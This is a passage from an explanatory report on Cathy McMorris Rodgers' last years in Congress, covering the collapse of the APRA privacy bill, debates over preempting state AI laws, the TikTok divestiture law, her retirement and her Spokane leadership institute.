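By then the bill's opponents wanted incompatible changes. State officials objected to preemption, and in May California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and more than a dozen of his counterparts had asked Congress to set minimum protections that states could exceed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw the cancellation as a chance to improve the preemption language and the rules on lawsuits, and it pointed to the more business-friendly laws of Texas and Virginia. McMorris Rodgers had argued the previous September that conflicting state laws failed to protect people equally and burdened small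 businesses. This was a reasonable case for a common standard, but it did not address the concerns of Californians who expected to lose protections they already had.

Republicans' main concern was the private right of action. Buddy Carter of Georgia said many Republicans on the committee were still wary of it. McMorris Rodgers had shared their concern, warning at a hearing in March 2023 that parts of the ADPPA might encourage abuse by plaintiffs' lawyers, who would prefer laws so strict that businesses were likely to break them. She apparently accepted the provision in 2024 to reach an agreement with Democrats.

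The latest version of the privacy bill would have banned ads targeted at people based on their activity across unaffiliated sites and apps. Advertising groups said the bill would "eviscerate" their industry, according to MediaPost's *House Committee Cancels Privacy Bill Markup*.

Civil rights groups turned against the bill because of the June 20 version. According to Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*, that version removed the provision on civil rights and algorithmic decisions, along with the right to opt out of such decisions. These were the parts of the bill that dealt most directly with AI. Removing them was presumably meant to win over Republicans, but the bill lost some of its natural supporters and still did not satisfy the party's leaders.

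Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise met the committee's Republicans on the eve of the markup without inviting McMorris Rodgers. Scalise reportedly criticized the bill and complained that she had not let him influence the drafting. Before the committee approved the bill, Carter had wanted a commitment that the full House would vote on it. With the leaders opposed, members had little reason to cast a difficult vote.

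McMorris Rodgers blamed "a lot of confusion and misrepresentation of what the bill does" and said the committee needed to regroup. She also appealed directly to the public, calling on "all moms, dads and freedom-loving Americans" to join her, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Neither reply addressed the complaint about lawsuits. Pallone was angrier and accused Republican leaders of interfering in the committee's work. Cantwell held a Senate hearing in July where she called AI "an accelerant to the urgency" of privacy legislation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript. The House committee never rescheduled its markup, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

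### Privacy and AI legislation since 2025

Guthrie succeeded McMorris Rodgers as chair and announced a "reset" on privacy. He set out to unite the committee's Republicans first and asked for public comments, which the IAPP's Cobun Zweifel-Keegan contrasted with the closed-door negotiations over APRA. A subcommittee held a hearing on the resulting Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act, on June 3, 2026. The bill immediately revived the argument over preemption. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that Hawaii's consumer protection office opposed the bill because it would stop states from passing stronger laws.

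Congress still had not passed a comprehensive privacy law by September 2026. That month, a subcommittee advanced a narrower Republican bill on parental consent and children's data after setting aside a ban on social media for children, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

McMorris Rodgers had put privacy legislation before AI legislation, and Guthrie, her successor, reversed that order. In May 2025 the committee approved a 10-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, although there was no federal privacy law. The Senate rejected the idea 99–1. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against it because Congress had not yet passed children's safety legislation and "an online privacy framework." McMorris Rodgers had made a similar argument, but Blackburn used it to defend state laws until Congress acted.

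President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt those that "impose undue burdens." The most prominent bipartisan proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in draft in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models but let them regulate how people use AI. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, noted that the draft met opposition within days and expected state laws to keep multiplying.

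### The TikTok law

McMorris Rodgers had more success with a single company, TikTok. In November 2022 she and James Comer, a Kentucky Republican, wrote to its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, about sharing data with China. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a Chinese company, and Chinese law can require companies to give the government information. Chew testified before her committee for about five hours on March 23, 2023. She told him in her opening statement, "Your platform should be banned." He denied that ByteDance was an agent of China and described a plan to store Americans' data on servers in the United States run by the American company Oracle.

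A year later Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok. If it refused, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop supporting the app in the United States or face large fines. McMorris Rodgers brought the bill to a committee vote on March 7, 2024, two days after its introduction. TikTok urged its users to call their representatives, but the committee approved the bill 50–0, and the House passed it 352–65 on March 13.

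The Senate did not take up that version. House leaders revised it to give ByteDance more time to sell and added it to a package with aid for Ukraine and Israel, which President Biden signed on April 24. The package also included a bill by Pallone and McMorris Rodgers, which the House had passed 414–0, that bars data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, from giving Americans' sensitive data to China and other foreign adversaries. It is a federal privacy law, though much narrower than the ADPPA or APRA.

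TikTok and ByteDance argued that the sale-or-ban law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on January 17, 2025, two weeks after McMorris Rodgers left office. The justices relied on the government's concern about data collection, which was the part of the case closest to her own work on privacy. They did not need to decide whether fear of Chinese propaganda would have been enough to justify the law.

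The law took effect on January 19, and TikTok briefly shut down in the United States. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in his first term, took office the next day and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause several times, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way.

In January 2026 TikTok's American business moved to a new joint venture, whose main backers are Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. The venture licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and retrains it on American data. Trump had declared that the deal met the law's terms, but that is open to doubt, because the law also forbids cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm. The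 law forced a change of ownership, but not the full separation from ByteDance that its supporters in Congress had described.

### Health prices, children's safety and energy

McMorris Rodgers also sponsored the Lower Costs, More Transparency Act, which would have strengthened requirements for hospitals and insurers to publish their prices. It would also have stopped Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, from paying more for some drug treatments because a patient received them at a hospital-owned clinic. The House passed it 320–71 on December 11, 2023, but the Senate never voted on it.

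The Kids Online Safety Act also stalled. Her committee approved a House version in September 2024, two months after the Senate passed its own by a vote of 91–3. House Republican leaders worried that the bill could lead platforms to censor speech and did not bring it to a floor vote.

Part of her energy agenda became law. H.R. 1, the Lower Energy Costs Act, combined bills from her committee and others to expand oil, gas and mineral production and speed up permits. The House passed it 225–204 in March 2023, and the Democratic Senate ignored it. But that June, Congress included some of the bill's limits on the length of environmental reviews in the agreement to raise the federal debt limit. She had worked on environmental reviews since her first term, when she chaired the task force on them. In May 2024 Biden signed a bill she had sponsored that banned imports of enriched uranium from Russia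 but allowed waivers through 2027 for power plants that had no other supply.

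## Why did she leave Congress, and what has she done since?

### The announcement

McMorris Rodgers announced on February 8, 2024, that she would not run for re-election that November. She was 54 and had chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee for 13 months. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Cathy McMorris Rodgers won't seek re-election in 2024*, she said she had decided after "much prayer and reflection" to serve eastern Washington "in new ways," but she did not say what those would be.

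The news surprised people in both parties, including Senator Cantwell. Greg Walden, McMorris Rodgers' predecessor as the committee's top Republican, said Washington insiders were messaging him in surprise that she would leave such a powerful post voluntarily. "Very seldom does somebody give it up early," he said. Stephen Kirby, acting chair of the Spokane County Democrats, said the party had seen no sign that she would retire and had already gathered material on her voting history, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Local politicians and leaders reflect on Rep. McMorris Rodgers’ surprise retirement announcement*.

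Roll Call's *Energy and Commerce Chair Rodgers won't run again* reported that she was also leading negotiations with the Senate on a large health care package and still working on a national privacy standard.

### How many years she gave up

Roll Call and The Spokesman-Review wrote that she could have led the committee's Republicans for another two years. Punchbowl News wrote in *McMorris Rodgers retiring. Who is up next on E&C?* that she was giving up her "last four years" in charge.

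The party's rule supports the lower figure. House Republicans limit committee chairs and ranking members to three consecutive two-year terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025). McMorris Rodgers was ranking member in 2021 and 2022 and chair in 2023 and 2024. That left her one term, from January 2025 to January 2027. Four years would be right only if her time as ranking member did not count.

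Republicans adopted the limit just before they took control of the House in 1995, because they wanted regular turnover in posts that some Democrats had held for decades. Joe Barton of Texas reached the same limit on her committee after the 2010 elections, having served one term as chair and two as ranking member, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republican 6-year ceilings for top committee posts turn 30*. In a 2019 report, the Congressional Institute argued that years in the minority should not count, since a ranking member has far less power than a chair, but Republicans have kept the rule.

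In November 2024, nine months after she announced that she would leave, Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. That would have given her a much better chance of passing her energy bills if she had stayed for another two years. In *McMorris Rodgers laments ‘breakdown of trust’ as she exits*, she nevertheless told Dumain (2024) that she was "at peace" with the decision.

### Her reasons and other people's explanations

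McMorris Rodgers gave timing and family as her reasons for leaving. She told the Spokane television station KREM 2 that she had considered leaving before and had never imagined serving so long. She said it seemed a good time to come home because she was approaching 20 years in the House and there was going to be "a new era in Washington, D.C." She had given birth to three children while in Congress, which no other member had done, and they were 17, 14 and 11 by the end of that year. She told Dumain she wanted to be "more present with my husband and my kids."

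She also told Dumain that her conflicts with party leaders over legislation had nothing to do with her decision to leave. The timing of the best-known conflict supports this, because Johnson and Scalise stopped the privacy markup in June, more than four months after her announcement.

Observers mostly attributed her departure to the previous year's turmoil in the House. The House took 15 rounds of voting to elect Kevin McCarthy speaker in January 2023, and hardline Republicans forced him out in October. The House then had no speaker for three weeks, until it elected Mike Johnson, whom McMorris Rodgers had nominated. The Spokesman-Review placed her among several establishment Republicans who had left or announced plans to leave since then.

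Members outside that group were leaving too. By the day of her announcement, 41 House members had said they would not seek re-election. She was the third Republican committee chair among them, according to Axios' *Powerful committee chair joins growing list of House GOP retirements*. Departing members had complained of low productivity, a toxic political environment and fatigue, but she did not give these as her reasons.

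Kim Wyman, a Republican and former Washington secretary of state, said that as districts became safer, members came to fear the other party less than a more extreme challenger from their own. She believed leaders like McMorris Rodgers were realizing they could no longer be as effective. Kitara Johnson, a personal friend, said the retirement had been "a long time coming." She mentioned the difficult recent elections, the growing polarization and what McMorris Rodgers had sacrificed as a mother, without claiming to know which had decided it.

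The family explanation has the best evidence, since McMorris Rodgers emphasized her family in the original statement and again in interviews months later. Wyman's explanation is plausible but is an inference. The remark about a "new era" might hint at it, or might only mean that a new administration was coming.

### Trust and the powers of Congress

She left unhappy with how the House worked. She told Dumain she was "very concerned about the breakdown of trust," including trust between committee chairs and party leaders. Johnson had helped stop her privacy bill eight months after she nominated him for speaker. He and Scalise had wanted her to cancel the committee vote. She resisted, then postponed the whole meeting instead of removing particular bills, a decision that also delayed nearly a dozen other bills.

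McMorris Rodgers had spent ten years in her party's leadership, but by 2024 she was defending the committees against it. "I don't believe it's good when you have leadership writing bills," she said.

In December 2024, 76 bills that her committee had approved with bipartisan support, 46 of them unanimously, were still waiting for a vote in the full House. Pallone blamed "the chaos of the leadership level." This backlog helps explain her frustration, although the count does not show why each bill stalled.

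Her other complaint was that Congress had given too much power to federal agencies. That summer the Supreme Court had overturned Chevron deference, a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. McMorris Rodgers urged colleagues to use the ruling to take back policymaking. She suggested, for example, that Congress pass legislation authorizing the work of agencies that presidents had created, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. She had wanted much the same for state agencies in Olympia. She also told KREM 2 that the House must reclaim its constitutional responsibilities for spending and oversight.

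She has applied this principle more cautiously to President Trump. In June 2025, a reporter asked her what the rule of law meant when his administration was deporting migrants without a chance to appear in court. She said due process was a constitutional right, but added that the government's highest responsibility was to protect the nation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Cathy McMorris Rodgers launches leadership institute after leaving Congress*. She repeated that Congress needed to exercise its authority. She had gone further while in Congress, voting in 2019 against his emergency declaration for the border wall.

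### Farewell and successors

Colleagues paid tribute to her on the House floor on the evening of December 10, 2024. Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, gave the half hour he controlled to Republicans who still wanted to speak. Pallone said he often accused Republicans of serving corporate interests, but that "it is never the case with her" (Congressional Record, *Thanking Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers for Her Service*, 2024). He recalled that when a hearing was about to turn into a shouting match, she would come over and ask how they could calm it down. He also praised her work on the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy package meant to encourage new reactors, which had become law that summer.

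Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, told the House that she had given up the conference chair after another woman decided to run for it. He was praising her grace, but his account also supports the view that Cheney's challenge influenced her decision in 2018.

In her own speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Recognizing Retiring U.S. Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers* (2024), she called herself "a farm kid" who had lived the American dream and said part of her mission had been to restore trust in the House. Much of the rest was thanks, including to her brother, who had managed her 2004 campaign, and her father, who had covered the district with her signs. She asked members to cultivate "more grace, love, and forgiveness." She made no complaints and said almost nothing about policy.

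She explained that idea more fully in The Christian Science Monitor's *Cathy McMorris Rodgers Q&A*, published the following week. Before Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement, a Jewish chief of staff who worked for her for ten years used to ask her to forgive anything he had done to offend her. She thought Capitol Hill needed a similar custom.

Her retirement took effect at noon on January 3, 2025, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican who had been Spokane County treasurer and a state senator, won her seat. Three Democrats had entered the race before she announced her retirement, but the district had favored Trump by 10 points in 2020. When she first arrived in Washington, an older congressman had called her a pink flamingo in the barnyard, and she later named an annual barbecue after the remark. On the day she announced her retirement, Baumgartner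 sent her a note saying that "the barnyard would certainly miss the flamingo." He ran for a second term in 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Michael Baumgartner seeks another two years in Congress* (2026).

Brett Guthrie, who succeeded her as committee chair, was already running for the post on the day she announced her retirement. He had a background in manufacturing and credited her with giving him the chance to learn health policy by making him chair of the health subcommittee.

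### The Leadership Institute

In June 2025, McMorris Rodgers launched the Cathy McMorris Rodgers Leadership Institute, a nonprofit based in Spokane. It was her first public move since leaving office. Its stated mission is to inspire "a rebirth of freedom and faith" in future leaders. Two of her former aides run it. Kristina Sabestinas, previously her district director, is executive director, and Dawn Sugasa is senior adviser.

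The money comes through a fund she set up in April 2025 at the Innovia Foundation, a community foundation in Spokane. It is a pass-through fund, designed to pay out donations rather than build an endowment. The launch announcement, published in the Lynnwood Times as *Former Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers launches Leadership Institute*, named no donors or amounts.

According to the announcement, the new institute would offer two annual fellowships to support local and national prayer networks. A fellow at every college and university in Washington state would help start chapters of national organizations that share the institute's mission. The institute would also hold seminars on virtue and faith in American life, work with schools to celebrate Constitution Day on September 17, and encourage people to display the American flag. Its "Issue Advocacy & Research Center" would study and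 promote policies in line with "America's founding principles."

McMorris Rodgers told The Center Square, a news service, that this center was still under development, that she did not plan to lobby and that the institute was not meant to be political. Promoting policies in public differs from lobbying officials over particular bills, so the plans do not contradict what she said about lobbying. Keeping the institute out of politics may be harder, since its announcement lists free markets among the values it wants leaders to uphold.

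She also said she did not see the separation of church and state as a problem, because Constitution Day is about the country's governing document and not religion. That is a reasonable answer for the school events, but it does not cover the college fellows, whose purpose is partly religious and who would work at both public and private universities.

There appear to be no news reports of the institute awarding fellowships, holding seminars or publishing research since its launch, so it is unclear how much of the plan it has carried out.

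### Public appearances since 2025

McMorris Rodgers does not appear to have joined a corporate board, taken an advisory post or commented publicly on AI since leaving Congress. Her known appearances have mostly been about leadership and trust. On November 6, 2025, she gave the keynote address at the Greater Spokane Valley Chamber of Commerce's *Annual Meeting* (2025), which Baumgartner attended. His congressional office's *Michael In The District* page wrongly dates the event to 2026, but the chamber's own report, *Sen. Mike Padden Lifetime Achievement Award* (2025), confirms the 2025 date. The award went to Padden, who had suggested one of McMorris Rodgers's first bills in Olympia.

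She returned to the Capitol on April 16, 2026, when the Energy and Commerce Committee unveiled her official portrait. Private donors paid for the portrait through the U.S. Capitol Historical Society. It shows her in the red dress she wore at the 2012 Republican convention, holding a gavel inscribed "In God We Trust." Johnson and McCarthy spoke at the ceremony, and former speakers John Boehner and Paul Ryan sent video messages. Johnson said he was speaker only because she had nominated him, according to The Spokesman-Review's *House Energy and Commerce Committee honors Cathy McMorris Rodgers with portrait*.

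In her remarks, she listed the TikTok law among the committee's achievements, although ByteDance still owned the app's algorithm. She also said the committee had acted "to restore Article I responsibility," referring to the part of the Constitution that sets out Congress's powers. The newspaper noted that Congress had deferred to Trump to an extraordinary degree since he returned to office.

After the ceremony, a reporter asked her about Trump's attacks on Pope Leo XIV and an image he had posted of himself as a Jesus-like figure. She paused for a long time. "I was disturbed," she said, "and I was reminded that I needed to be praying for him."
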